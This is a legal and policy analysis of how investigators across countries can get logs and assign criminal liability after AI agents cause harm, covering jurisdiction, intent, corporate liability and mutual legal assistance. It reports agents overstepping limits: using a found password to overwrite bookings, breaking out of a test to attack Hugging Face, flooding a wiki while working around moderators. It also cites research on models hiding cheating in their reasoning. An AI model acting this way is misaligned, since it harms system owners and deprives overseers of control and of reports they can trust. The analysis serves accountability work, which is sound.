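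Pustozerova and colleagues point out that, even for high-risk systems, the EU AI Act does not prescribe specific log fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. They also warn that the six-month minimum period for keeping logs may end before anyone notices that an attacker has gradually compromised a system. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that typical system logs also miss breakdowns between people and AI, such as confusion over who was supposed to check the agent's work.

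### One overwritten booking

One of the bookings that the agent overwrote in Kenya was for a container bound for Rotterdam. We will suppose that everyone has kept their records.

The freight company's database shows that a staff account changed the destination to Santos at 15:40:24 Nairobi time (12:40:24 UTC). A backup contains the original booking, and the web server's log contains the address in Singapore. So far, this could be sabotage by an employee or a thief using a stolen password.

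The host in Singapore can match the address to a server rented by the Brazilian software firm. The host's network records show a connection to the freight company at 12:41:54 universal time, 90 seconds after the time in the Kenyan log. The agent's earlier visits to the site show the same gap, so the Kenyan server's clock is slow. Unless investigators correct for this, the booking will seem to have changed before the agent gave the command.

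The Brazilian firm's logs connect the server to the importer's account and show that the importer's instruction asked only for the cost of shipping. They also contain the full booking page, including a warning that saving the form would replace an existing booking. The scaffolding shortened long pages before passing them to the model, to save money.

The American company's log shows that the input the model received at 12:41:50 did not include the warning. In its reasoning, the model treated saving the form as the way to display a price, and two seconds later it issued the command to save.

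Together, these records suggest that the overwriting came largely from the Brazilian firm's page-shortening code, although the model's use of a password it had found is a separate problem. The Brazilian firm's logs might suggest the same thing, but the firm is a possible defendant and could have edited them. The American company also has an interest in blaming someone else. If the two companies' separately kept records agree on what the model received, investigators have much better evidence than either company could provide alone.

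The Kenyan police would probably not get all four sets of records in time. Suppose the booking changed on 2 March, and the police took two weeks to get the firm's name from Singapore and another three to learn from Brazil which model it used. They would contact the American company on 6 April. Under a default 30-day policy, the company would have deleted its log by 1 April. An early preservation request could stop the deletion, but the police would have to know which company to ask and give it enough information to find the right account.

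### How far to trust them

Even a complete set of logs may lack the model's full reasoning. When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, it showed users summaries of the model's reasoning and withheld the original text. Other developers have since done something similar. The Brazilian firm might therefore have only a summary, which could omit the sentence that explains the overwriting. Investigators should ask the model developer whether it kept the original and, if so, request it.

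The original reasoning may not reflect the real cause of an act either. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Training can make the problem worse. Ezell and colleagues cite research by Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that penalising a model for writing about cheating could teach it to hide the cheating. To judge how far to trust a reasoning trace, investigators therefore need to know whether the developer rewarded or penalised the model for the content of its reasoning during training.

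Investigators can also compare the explanation in the agent's trace with its actions. If the agent in Kenya read a price after each save and moved straight on to the next booking, its behaviour supports the explanation. If it saved bookings without reading the price, investigators should doubt the explanation.

Re-running the incident can help test a cause, but the agent may act differently the second time because models usually choose their words partly at random. Ezell and colleagues advise developers to record the model version, the random seed (the number that starts the random process) and the temperature (a setting for how much the output varies). Even with these settings fixed, small rounding differences between computers can change a word and then everything that follows. Investigators should therefore run the task many times. If the agent overwrote bookings in 60 of 100 runs without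 the warning and in 2 of 100 with it, they would have good evidence that the missing warning mattered, though not proof of what happened in the original run.

The model may no longer be available for such a test. Developers update and retire models, and a product can keep its name while the model behind it changes. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights (the numbers that training produces) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This helps, but a faithful test also needs the old system prompt, scaffolding and safety filters. Even if the model survives, investigators may not be allowed to run it, as METR found with OpenAI's internal research model.

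Companies also have legitimate reasons to redact what they hand over. Logs can contain personal data about people unconnected to the case, and scaffolding code may be a trade secret. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest different levels of detail for public reports, court cases and attempts to reproduce an incident. They also describe an attacker who provokes an incident so that the resulting report exposes a competitor's secrets. In a court case, the company choosing the redactions may be the one with something to lose, so a neutral expert should be able to compare the redacted records with the originals.

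The same conflict of interest arises because a developer decides which logs to export and may be the only party able to explain them. The logs may also be false, since an agent with enough access could alter them. Developers can limit this risk by sending each entry straight to storage that neither the agent nor ordinary staff can change.

An investigator could also question the agent directly, but Riper (2026) warns in *Agentic AI as Evidence* that the agent's answers may include inventions, omissions or explanations made up after the event. Riper recommends using the answers only to find underlying records, such as prompts, tool calls and approvals.

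### In court

A court first has to be satisfied that a record is authentic, meaning that it is what the party offering it says it is. For a log, this usually requires evidence of which system produced it and how. The chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held or copied the log since, helps show that nobody changed it. Investigators can strengthen both kinds of evidence by calculating a hash, a short digital fingerprint, when they first copy the log. If anyone alters the copy, its hash will no longer match.

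Section 106B of Kenya's Evidence Act provides for a certificate from someone responsible for the device or activity that produced an electronic record. Under section 78A, judges deciding how much weight to give digital evidence consider how reliably it was generated and stored, how its integrity was protected and how its source was identified. The source of an entry in an agent's log is particularly hard to identify when the login belongs to one person, the instruction came from another and the command came from a model.

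An authentic log can still be hard to understand, so the court will often need an expert. A proposed US federal rule, Rule 707, covers machine-generated evidence that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. Such evidence would have to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony even if no expert witness presented it. The version Riper quotes from January 2026 exempts the output of simple scientific instruments. The rule probably matters less for a plain list of commands than for an AI system's analysis of them. A lawyer who wanted to use an analysis like METR's, which AI agents largely carried out, would have to show that the method was reliable.

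The engineer who understands the log may be in San Francisco, and a Kenyan court cannot normally force that person to testify in Nairobi. A written certificate can sometimes replace testimony. In US criminal trials, for instance, the custodian of foreign business records can certify them in writing instead of appearing. But a court may still need a witness to explain why the scaffolding dropped a warning.

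The defence may also argue that foreign police gathered the evidence unlawfully. US courts generally admit evidence that foreign police collected in their own country, even by methods the Constitution would forbid in the United States, unless the conduct was shocking or American officers were closely involved. Courts in other countries may put more weight on whether the search was lawful where it took place.

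A defendant faces a further disadvantage when the decisive log is abroad, because prosecutors can ask another government for help but a defendant often cannot make the same request. If the American company supplied ten pages of a thousand-page log, the importer on trial in Kenya might have no way to get the rest, and the judge would have to decide how much weight to give the ten pages.

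## Which country may investigate, and for what offence

Before Kenyan police can ask Brazil or the United States to compel a company to hand over its logs, they need jurisdiction over the conduct and a crime to investigate. Jurisdiction is rarely the obstacle, since several countries can usually claim it when an AI agent breaks into a computer system. A crime is harder to establish because laws against computer intrusion mostly punish people who mean to break in, and in several of the best documented cases of 2026 nobody seems to have intended a break-in.

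### Grounds for claiming a case

In the *Lotus* case, the Permanent Court of International Justice let Turkey treat the collision as a crime committed in Turkey because the French officer's mistake had taken effect on a Turkish ship, which the court regarded as equivalent to Turkish territory. The court left open whether the victims' nationality would have been enough on its own. It accepted that France also had a claim, and called this concurrent jurisdiction. The judges split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case. States later changed the rule for collisions at sea by treaty, but the reasoning about effects still matters for computer crime, where the attacker and the damage are often in different countries.

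Article 22 of the Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, lists the grounds on which a state must or may claim jurisdiction over a cybercrime. Article 22 of the UN Convention against Cybercrime does the same.

| Ground | Budapest Convention | UN convention |
|---|---|---|
| The offence took place on the state's territory | Required | Required |
| The offender is a national | Required if the conduct is also a crime where it took place, or took place outside any state's territory; states may opt out | Optional |
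| The victim is a national | Not listed | Optional |
| The victim is the state itself | Not listed | Optional |

Neither list is exhaustive, so a state may add grounds from its own law. According to the explanatory report to the Budapest Convention, a state has territorial jurisdiction when the attacked computer is on its soil, even if the attacker is elsewhere. Kenya could therefore claim the freight company's case on territory alone. Singapore might do the same because the agent's program ran there, and Portugal because the importer typed the instruction there. An agent has no nationality, so a claim based on the offender's nationality has to rest on the nationality of a person or company behind the agent.

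American hacking law can cover both computers abroad and hackers abroad. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), protects computers that affect US commerce, and in 2001 Congress made clear that these include computers in other countries. The same year, a federal court in Connecticut let prosecutors try Aleksey Ivanov, who had broken into a Connecticut company's computers from Russia. The court reasoned that the harm had occurred in Connecticut and that Congress had meant the law to apply abroad. Like the officer in the *Lotus* case, Ivanov could be tried because he was in the prosecuting country. The FBI had lured him to Seattle with a fake job interview.

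Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a "significant link" with the United Kingdom. For unauthorised access, this link exists if either the accused or the target computer was there at the time. An American developer whose agent broke into a hospital's computer in Leeds would therefore be within the Act's territorial reach, although a prosecutor would still have to prove the offence. Since 2015 the Act has also covered British nationals who act abroad, provided the conduct is also a crime in the country where they act.

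### When several countries claim the same case

Under the Budapest Convention, states with competing claims must consult "where appropriate" to decide the best place to prosecute. The explanatory report allows a state to delay or decline if it thinks consulting would damage its own investigation. The UN convention requires states to consult, with the aim of coordinating their actions, once one learns that another is investigating the same conduct. Neither treaty ranks the grounds for jurisdiction, sets a deadline or names anyone to decide if the talks fail, so a state can consult in good faith and then proceed as planned.

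Having jurisdiction may not be enough to bring a suspect to trial, as the case of Gary McKinnon shows. US prosecutors accused McKinnon of breaking into 97 military and NASA computers from a home in London, and both countries had jurisdiction. After a ten-year fight, the British government refused extradition in 2012 on human rights grounds. Two months later, British prosecutors decided not to bring a case either, partly because it would be difficult to bring the American evidence and witnesses to London.

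In agent cases, the logs and the engineers are usually in the developer's home state. That gives this state a strong practical advantage in any consultation with other states, although it may have less reason to act when the damage is abroad. A victim state can't improve its position through extradition, because companies can't be extradited and an engineer can be extradited only for a crime the engineer committed.

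Parallel investigations also create a risk of double prosecution. Within the EU, a final judgment in one member state generally stops the others from prosecuting the same acts. No general rule of this kind applies between the United States and European countries, so an acquittal in Vienna would not prevent a trial in San Francisco.

### Who could investigate DseWiki?

At least three countries may have a claim to investigate the flooding of the German-language wiki by OpenAI's agents in 2026. The agents were not a released product. If they ran in the United States, American authorities could claim jurisdiction because the conduct took place on US territory. They could also claim it on the basis of OpenAI's nationality, if US law allowed it. The traffic came from Microsoft Azure, which has data centres in many countries, so its source does not establish where the agents ran.

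Austria's claim depends on where the server is. Helmut Leitner, who provides the hosting, lives in Austria, but a host can rent a machine anywhere. If the server is in Austria, the damage took place there and Austria has territorial jurisdiction. Germany would have the same claim if the server were in Germany, because section 9 of its Criminal Code treats an offence as committed both where the offender acted and where the result occurred. If the server is elsewhere, Germany could still rely on section 7, which covers crimes abroad against German nationals if the conduct is also punishable where it took place. Investigators would then need to show that the operator, or someone else the law counts as a victim, is German.

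Neither treaty makes the site's language a ground of jurisdiction. Switzerland, or any other country, would also have only a weak claim based on programmers there reading the wiki. Readers who find pages full of nonsense are affected in some way, but unlawful access is an offence against whoever controls the computer.

All three countries would have trouble naming the offence. The explanatory report to the Budapest Convention says that using a system open to the public is access "with right", and DseWiki let anybody edit it. OpenAI apparently had not allowed its agents to post, but only the wiki's owner could decide who might use the wiki. German and Austrian law on unlawful access also requires the intruder to get past a security barrier, which an open wiki does not have. Prosecutors might do better with an offence of interfering with a computer system, since the agents flooded the wiki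 and worked around the moderator's deletions. Under the Convention, though, the interference must seriously hinder the system, and somebody must have intended that.

### A break-in that nobody intended

The Budapest Convention, like the UN convention, requires states to criminalise access without right only when it is intentional. A defence lawyer could therefore argue that nobody committed the crime, however much damage the agent did. On this argument, the agent cannot commit the crime because it is not a person in law, and the people who set it to work did not mean to get into a computer without permission. They wanted something else, such as a shipping price or a test score.

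Criminal law sometimes punishes accidents. In the *Lotus* case, Turkey convicted a French officer of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced him to 80 days in prison, although he had not meant to sink the other ship. If an agent running hospital equipment killed a patient, prosecutors in most countries could likewise ask whether somebody had been criminally negligent. The cybercrime treaties, however, do not require states to criminalise breaking into a computer through carelessness.

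The offence then depends on what people knew and intended. KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry, who leads work on AI and national security at the Future of Life Institute, how the law would treat the attack on Hugging Face if a foreign state had carried it out deliberately. Chaudhry thought it would probably be a criminal violation of the CFAA. Schneier similarly suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. Hugging Face's computers would have recorded much the same events in these hypothetical attacks as in the real one.

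### What the deployer asked for

Prosecutors can infer a user's intention from the instructions the user gave the agent. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an analysis of the CFAA by the law firm Alston & Bird, groups the possible cases by those instructions.

If the user told the agent to hack, it is a tool and the user has committed an ordinary crime. The group that used Claude Code for espionage in 2025 would be an example. At the other extreme, an agent authorised to look for weaknesses in one system may break into somebody else's, although neither its developer nor its operator could reasonably have expected this. The firm thinks criminal intent would then be much harder to prove, unless the operator had ignored warnings, switched off safety controls or knowingly given the agent too much access.

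The difficult cases in between involve broad or vague instructions. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else from the class. Asking for a place in a full class is hardly an instruction to hack, since places often open up when people cancel. The case for treating the user as a knowing participant would be stronger if they had watched the agent do the same thing the week before. Alston & Bird suggest asking whether the intrusion was foreseeable enough for the user's decision to count as knowing participation.

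That may stretch the word "knowing" too far. Foreseeability is a familiar test for negligence, but a person can fail to know something they should have foreseen. The firm's better argument is wilful blindness, which US courts can treat as equivalent to knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court required a defendant to believe that a fact was highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The court expressly set this standard above recklessness. A deployer that never thought to check what its agent was doing would not meet it, but one that suspected the agent of breaking into websites and turned off the logs to avoid finding out might.

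In the Kenyan example, the importer had asked only for the cost of shipping. Prosecutors therefore have no basis for a case against the importer, unless the importer learned about the login during the two days the agent was running and let it continue.

### Recklessness and the Morris worm

The attack on Hugging Face came from a test in which OpenAI had told its models to exploit software weaknesses, though not those at Hugging Face. The instruction made an intrusion easier to foresee, and lawyers have debated whether OpenAI was reckless.

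Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, think prosecutors have a plausible case under section 1030(a)(5)(B) of the CFAA, which covers recklessly causing damage. On their theory, a company disregards a known risk if it turns off a powerful model's safeguards, sets it to exploit vulnerabilities and leaves it a route to the outside world, even a restricted one. They advise companies to record who approved each reduction in safeguards and why, since a documented risk assessment could be an effective defence.

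Above the Law's *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* disputes that OpenAI was reckless. Testers routinely remove a model's safeguards to find out how dangerous it could be, which the article compares to removing a car's brakes for a crash test. OpenAI had also tried to keep the models contained.

More evidence against OpenAI has come out since, including the security alerts that its staff had handled before the attack. According to KIberblick's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI nach Agenten-Hack* (2026), California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in tests. Only the incidents before July would help show what the company knew at the time. The paper introducing ExploitGym, the benchmark used in the test, had also given some warning. In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, seldo notes that GPT-5.5 captured 210 of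 the test's flags, but 90 of them did not count because the model had used a different vulnerability from the one assigned. That is evidence that models stray from the assigned method, but doing so is quite different from attacking another company.

This evidence makes the accusation of recklessness more persuasive, but the theory has a more basic problem, because OpenAI did not intend the unauthorised access. Section 1030(a)(5)(B), as Cohen and colleagues themselves quote it, applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and then recklessly causes damage, so recklessness can replace only the intention to do damage.

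The best-known precedent has the same limit. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a self-copying program, on the early internet to expose weaknesses in its security. He had tried to limit how often it copied itself but misjudged the rate, and computers around the United States slowed or crashed. Schneier compares the Hugging Face attack to the Morris worm, as another experiment that escaped from the lab, and asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the CFAA.

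In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld Morris's conviction even though he had not wanted to cause damage. The court held that the law at the time required him to have intended the access but not the harm. Morris had intended the access, because he wrote his worm to guess passwords and exploit flaws so that it could enter computers where he had no account. The case would be a strong precedent against a developer that deliberately sent an agent into other people's computers without expecting the damage, but a weak one against a developer that meant the agent to stay out of them.

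Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a civil case in which a court allowed a claim over a remote software update that had unintentionally damaged a car. The case differs in that Porsche meant to send the update to the car, whereas OpenAI did not mean to send anything to Hugging Face.

Civil rulings on AI agents have not settled the matter either. In March, a federal court barred Perplexity's browser agent from helping Amazon's customers shop on the site (Wu, 2026). Alston & Bird saw the ruling as a sign that courts might focus on the company supervising an agent, whether or not a person had directed each access. But on 5 August, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, an appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in its CFAA claim. The agents in that case were also working for human users, so it offers little guidance on an agent that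 accesses a system nobody asked it to access.

### Britain and Germany

Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) is more cautious about British law. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act requires an intention to secure unauthorised access, which the firm does not think was present. It sees a possible gap in the law where a company negligently or recklessly releases a system that can do serious harm.

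A person can commit the offence in section 3 of the Act by being reckless about whether an act will impair a computer, but must still know that the act is unauthorised. American law is similar, in that recklessness is enough for the damage but not for the intrusion itself.

The Act could be harder on a victim than on a developer. Mishcon de Reya warn that laws of this kind may not distinguish between defensive and offensive access. If a victim's staff followed an agent to a server it had taken over and entered that server without the owner's permission, they would be doing so on purpose.

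The Budapest Convention leaves the meaning of "intentionally" to national law, and some countries define it more broadly. In Germany, people can act intentionally if they recognise that a result is possible and accept it. A German prosecutor could try to show that a developer knew its agents might break into other companies and went ahead regardless. The developer would reply that it had built a sealed test environment and trusted it to contain the agents. If the court believed this, the developer would have been negligent at most, and German law does not punish negligent data theft. A record of earlier escapes would make this claim harder to believe.

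### Can the company be guilty?

Above the Law offers another way to find intent. It cites a paper by Daniel Gervais and John Nay which argues that the law should judge intent by how an actor functions, without asking whether it has a mind. This test fits the agents' behaviour reasonably well, since the models were plainly trying to get into Hugging Face's systems. But a court can't punish an agent, and the article concludes that OpenAI and its staff have a very good case that they are not criminally responsible. To convict the company, a court would need a rule that attributes the agent's intent to its developer.

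The existing rules transfer guilt from people to companies. US federal law can hold a company criminally liable for a crime an employee commits in the course of the job, at least partly for the company's benefit. Some American courts also combine what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court approved this approach for a bank whose staff each knew part of what the law required the bank to report. Prosecutors could try a similar argument against OpenAI, where one team had seen agents using a message board and others had dealt with separate security alerts. They might prove that the company as a whole knew its agents were getting out, but that would not prove it intended them to enter Hugging Face.

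Article 12 of the Budapest Convention makes a company liable for poor supervision, but only if a "natural person", meaning a human being, committed an offence for the company's benefit while acting under its authority. A failure of supervision or control by someone in a leading position must have made that offence possible. The explanatory report refers to offences by a company's "agent", but in the older sense of a person who acts on its behalf. An AI agent is not a natural person, and an employee who has committed no offence does not meet the requirement either.

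Article 18 of the UN convention, the equivalent rule, does not mention supervision and depends on the same intentional offences. Under either treaty a state may make a company's liability civil or administrative, but this changes only the penalty, and somebody must still have committed the offence.

Australia's Criminal Code comes closer to basing liability on the organisation's own fault. A prosecutor can prove a company's intention or recklessness by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the breach. This could matter because OpenAI's agents reportedly attacked Australian government sites. But the Code still requires a prohibited act by an employee, officer or agent of the company, and no court has decided whether software can be an agent in that sense.

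States could close the gap by making it an offence to run a dangerous agent without reasonable containment. The crime would be the developer's own carelessness, so prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended to break in. Legislators would have to define "reasonable" fairly tightly, or the law would discourage the tests that reveal what a model can do.

### What dual criminality does to a request

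A new offence in the victim state would not be enough to get the records. Many states will use compulsory powers for another country only if the conduct is a crime in both, a rule called dual criminality. If Kenya made it a crime to run an agent recklessly and the United States did not, a US court might have no power to order the search Kenya wanted, even if Kenya could prove that the agent had wrecked the bookings.

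Regis (2026), in *Dual criminality in the digital age*, distinguishes between a strict dual criminality test, which requires the same offence in both countries, and a flexible one, which requires only that the underlying conduct be a crime in both. Article 25 of the Budapest Convention adopts the flexible version for states that require dual criminality. This solves the problem of one country calling an act computer fraud and another calling it unauthorised access. It does not help when the requested state has no crime that covers an unintended intrusion. Regis, a Rwandan judge, gives the example of Rwanda investigating a phishing attack and asking Germany for evidence, which Germany might refuse if its law did not criminalise the same preparatory acts.

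The seriousness of the offence may also matter. A US judge can issue a search warrant for a foreign authority only if the conduct would carry more than a year in prison under American law. Under the CFAA, obtaining information through unauthorised access carries at most a year for a first offence, unless an aggravating factor such as commercial gain applies. It would therefore help Kenyan police to mention that the agent was copying prices for a business.

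The missing intention may not cause much trouble at the start of an investigation. The Kenyan police know that somebody used a stolen password and overwrote a week of bookings. That looks like ordinary hacking, which is a crime in all five countries, and the police can truthfully say they suspect it. But if the first set of logs suggests that nobody meant the agent to log in, the police have to disclose this when they request the second set, and the requested state may find that there is no longer a crime to investigate. A developer's early announcement that its agent acted by accident may have the same effect, whether or not it is true.

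If a company replies that the harm was an accident, police could reasonably answer that they need the logs to find out whether it was. A company's own account of what its staff intended does not settle the question, especially before anyone outside has read the records. Investigators should keep the possibility of a deliberate offence open for as long as the evidence supports it. They should ask for staff messages and security alerts as well as the agent's log, because the messages are more likely than the log to show what the people in charge knew.

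### Has anyone been charged?

By early December 2026, no prosecutor was publicly known to have charged an AI developer over a break-in by its agents. By the end of July, Alston & Bird had found no criminal CFAA cases about autonomous hacking. A few days later, Cohen and colleagues wrote that no court had decided how to measure intent in such a case.

The US government has called for prosecutions in general terms. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which tells the attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Cohen and colleagues report that this includes "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" for later criminal or unlawful use. The wording fits a person who sends an agent to steal data more closely than it fits a developer whose test went wrong. Alston & Bird note that the order creates no new offences.

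State authorities have mostly used civil powers against OpenAI. Delaware's Department of Justice served the company with an investigative subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). California sued on 16 November. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and creating a public nuisance, and wants a judge to order changes and take away any profits from the risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The attorney general calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Arguing foreseeability is useful in a civil case because the state does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted to get into Hugging Face. OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab had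 identified.

Florida opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April, but it concerned a chatbot's advice. *When AI advice enters a murder case* (Currier, 2026) quotes Politico's report that the state's attorney general accused ChatGPT of giving "significant advice" to the suspect in a university shooting that killed two people. The attorney general said a person who had given the same advice would face a murder charge.

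## Mutual legal assistance: procedure, delays and refusals

When an AI developer's records are abroad, prosecutors usually need mutual legal assistance (MLA) to get the most important ones. MLA has helped solve murders and break up ransomware gangs. But it usually takes months, and in April 2026 the United States reportedly refused to provide it for a French investigation involving an AI chatbot.

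### One request, step by step

Suppose a prosecutor in Lisbon is investigating the Kenyan freight case and wants to see the inputs and outputs of the American company's model from the minute before the agent overwrote the Rotterdam booking.

Asking the company directly would probably fail. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *The EU's E-Evidence Package Takes Effect Today* explains that the US Electronic Communications Privacy Act bars the disclosure of communications content to foreign governments unless an exception applies. Congress passed the Act in 1986 with telephone and email companies in mind, so lawyers could dispute whether it covers an agent's exchanges with a model. A cautious company will probably insist on a US court order either way.

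The prosecutor therefore drafts a request that must meet both Portuguese and American standards. US law sets a different threshold for each kind of record.

| Record | What US authorities generally need |
|---|---|
| Account holder's name, payment method, login times | A subpoena, for which relevance to the investigation is enough |
| Other records without content, such as which model handled each call | A court order, based on specific facts suggesting that the records matter to the case |
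| Prompts, outputs and other content | A search warrant, based on probable cause |

Probable cause means facts that make it fairly likely that evidence of a crime will be found in a particular place. The Lisbon prosecutor has to explain how the Kenyan log led to a server in Singapore, how the server led to the Brazilian firm, and how the firm's records led to one account at the American company at 12:41:50. A statement that the agent "probably used this company's model" would not be enough, and a request for everything in the account since January would be too broad. The facts linking the account to the crime are in Brazil, so the prosecutor may have to finish an MLA request to Brazil before they can write the one to the United States.

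A translator then puts the request into English, and Portugal's central authority, the Prosecutor General's Office, checks it and sends it to Washington. There, lawyers at the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs, the US central authority, check the request against the treaty and US law. If they think it contains too few facts, they ask Lisbon for more, which requires further drafting and translation. To reduce such problems, the office's Cyber Unit trains foreign prosecutors in US legal standards.

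Once the request is good enough, a US government lawyer turns it into an application to a federal judge. That lawyer has to divide their time between foreign requests and American cases. If the judge wants more facts, the request can go all the way back to the Portuguese police.

When the company receives the order, it searches for the records, but it may have deleted the log by then. It may also ask for clarification or challenge the order in court.

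US officials may then review the material and remove anything the order does not cover. This is quick for a few emails, but an agent can produce thousands of pages in two days, and an official has to decide which parts a foreign prosecutor may see.

Finally, the records go back through Washington to Lisbon. If they point to a second account, the prosecutor has to submit a new request. Kenya, where the harm occurred, does not automatically receive a copy, and Portugal would probably need American consent to share one.

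### How long it takes

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime's *Comprehensive Study on Cybercrime* (2013) drew on information from 69 states. Those that gave response times for mutual legal assistance (MLA) reported a median of 150 days. In December 2013 the President's Review Group, a panel that President Obama had appointed to examine US surveillance, put the average for requests to the United States at about ten months, but did not explain how it had calculated this. A year later, the Council of Europe's committee on the Budapest Convention assessed MLA using questionnaires to member states. It found that six to 24 months appeared to be the norm and that "many requests and thus investigations are abandoned".

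All three figures are more than a decade old, but EU practitioners still describe delays of several months to over a year. The US Department of Justice's *Performance Budget FY 2027 Congressional Submission* states that the Office of International Affairs "cannot keep up with the ever-growing demand" and that foreign partners risk longer waits. It requests 14 new posts under three programme increases, for work on fraud and child exploitation, but none of them is for that office.

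The most recent European evidence comes from Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026), which covers requests made in 2024. Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, asked judicial authorities to name their three main problems in obtaining electronic evidence from other countries, and received 63 replies from across all 27 member states.

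| Problem | Requests within the EU | Requests to countries outside the EU |
|---|---|---|
| MLA takes too long | 38% | 73% |
| No timely reply in urgent cases | 25% | 38% |
| Partial replies | 29% | 37% |
| Short or missing data retention | 27% | 33% |
| Hard to identify which data to request | 16% | 30% |
| Hard to draft the request | 11% | 14% |
| US free speech objections | Not listed | 6% |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because most requests within the EU use a faster instrument, the European Investigation Order. Even so, the gap suggests that prosecutors find delay a much bigger problem with requests to countries outside the EU.

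The survey also suggests how often evidence is lost to delay. Forty-one percent of respondents said they had at least once found that data held abroad was gone by the time they requested it, 16 percent said they had not, and 43 percent had made no such requests that year. About seven in ten of those who had made requests had therefore been too late at least once. The question covered every kind of request, so the losses cannot all be attributed to MLA. But OpenAI and Anthropic normally keep API prompts and outputs for 30 days, a fifth of the 150-day median in the UN study.

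None of these numbers measures how often MLA fails. An average response time excludes unanswered requests and may not count the weeks police spent drafting them. Europol and Eurojust collected opinions from people who chose to respond, and did not time any requests.

The largest gap in MLA statistics is probably the requests that officers never send. No statistic counts the officers who give up on a case because they expect a year's wait. In a separate survey of EU police, 57 percent of officers said the type of request they used most was a direct request to a company, and only 14 percent said MLA. One officer who had obtained server images directly from a country outside the EU wrote that MLA would have been "useless in the case".

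Agent cases are too new to appear separately in the data. In the same police survey, 8 percent of officers named AI platforms among the online services that mattered most to their investigations in 2024, compared with none the year before. Those officers may mostly have wanted to know what suspects had typed into chatbots, which is easier to request than an agent's tool calls and reasoning.

### Grounds for refusing

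Most delayed requests eventually get some kind of answer, but the requested state is allowed to refuse. The grounds for refusal come from the treaty between the two countries, the requested state's own law, or the Budapest Convention where no other treaty applies.

Dual criminality is a difficulty in agent cases because an intrusion that nobody intended may not be a crime in the requested state. A state can also refuse if helping would damage its sovereignty, security, public order or "other essential interests". No treaty defines essential interests precisely, and a government that regards its AI companies as strategically important could try to include their trade secrets. The explanatory report to the Budapest Convention advises states to keep their grounds for refusal narrow and use them with restraint, but no court can overrule a state that ignores this advice.

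The political offence exception covers crimes such as treason and sedition, and sometimes ordinary crimes committed as part of a political struggle. It concerns what the suspect did, so a government that thinks the prosecutors have political motives would usually have to rely instead on its essential interests or on a clause against persecution.

Requests to the United States are a particular problem when they concern speech, because the First Amendment protects much that other democracies punish. Holocaust denial is a crime in France and Germany but lawful in the United States, so an American judge would have no basis for a warrant. This difference in law matters more for chatbots than for agents that break into computers, since logging in with somebody else's password is not protected speech.

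Central authorities also turn away cases they consider too small to justify the work. Agents could make this a serious obstacle. If one agent cost 5,000 people in 30 countries €200 each, the total loss would be €1 million, but each country's prosecutor might be asking for help with a few dozen minor complaints.

The Budapest Convention requires a state to consider helping in part, or with conditions, before refusing a request. For example, a state could hand over an agent's log with the scaffolding code removed, or help with an intrusion charge but not with one about speech.

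### Paris, X and Grok

Grok is a released chatbot built into the social network X, and Elon Musk controls both. Grok is not an agent, but the French investigation is the clearest test so far of MLA in a case about an AI system's output, because the alleged harm was in France while the companies' leaders, and presumably many of the relevant records, were in the United States.

According to *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026), the case began in January 2025 with two complaints about changes to X's recommendation algorithm, rather than about AI. One came from Éric Bothorel, a member of parliament, and the other from a public official who worked in cybersecurity. Paris prosecutors opened a formal criminal investigation in July. X said it had not complied with their demands, which by its account included access to the algorithm and real-time data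 on every user's posts.

Grok became part of the case in November 2025, after it wrote posts in French that questioned the use of gas chambers at Auschwitz. Around the new year, it produced large numbers of sexualised images of women and children at users' request, and French lawmakers complained again. X announced restrictions on 14 January, but they did not fully work in later tests.

On 3 February 2026 investigators searched X's offices in Paris. Agence Europe's *Europol supports French authorities in investigation against social network X* (2026) reported that Europol had sent a specialist to help analyse Grok's algorithms. Prosecutors also summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, and called other employees as witnesses. The public prosecutor, Laure Beccuau, described the approach as constructive and said the aim was for X to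 comply with French law in France. X denied wrongdoing and, as DW reported, called the case a "politicized criminal investigation".

Two days before the interviews, the Wall Street Journal reported that the US Justice Department had refused to help the French investigation of X. Reuters' *US Justice Department refuses to assist French probe into Musk's X* (2026) says the Journal cited a letter dated 17 April from the department's Office of International Affairs. Brussels Signal's *US Justice Department refuses to help French counterpart investigating X* (2026) reports that the two-page letter to France's justice ministry rejected several requests, including efforts to compel interviews with Musk and X executives.

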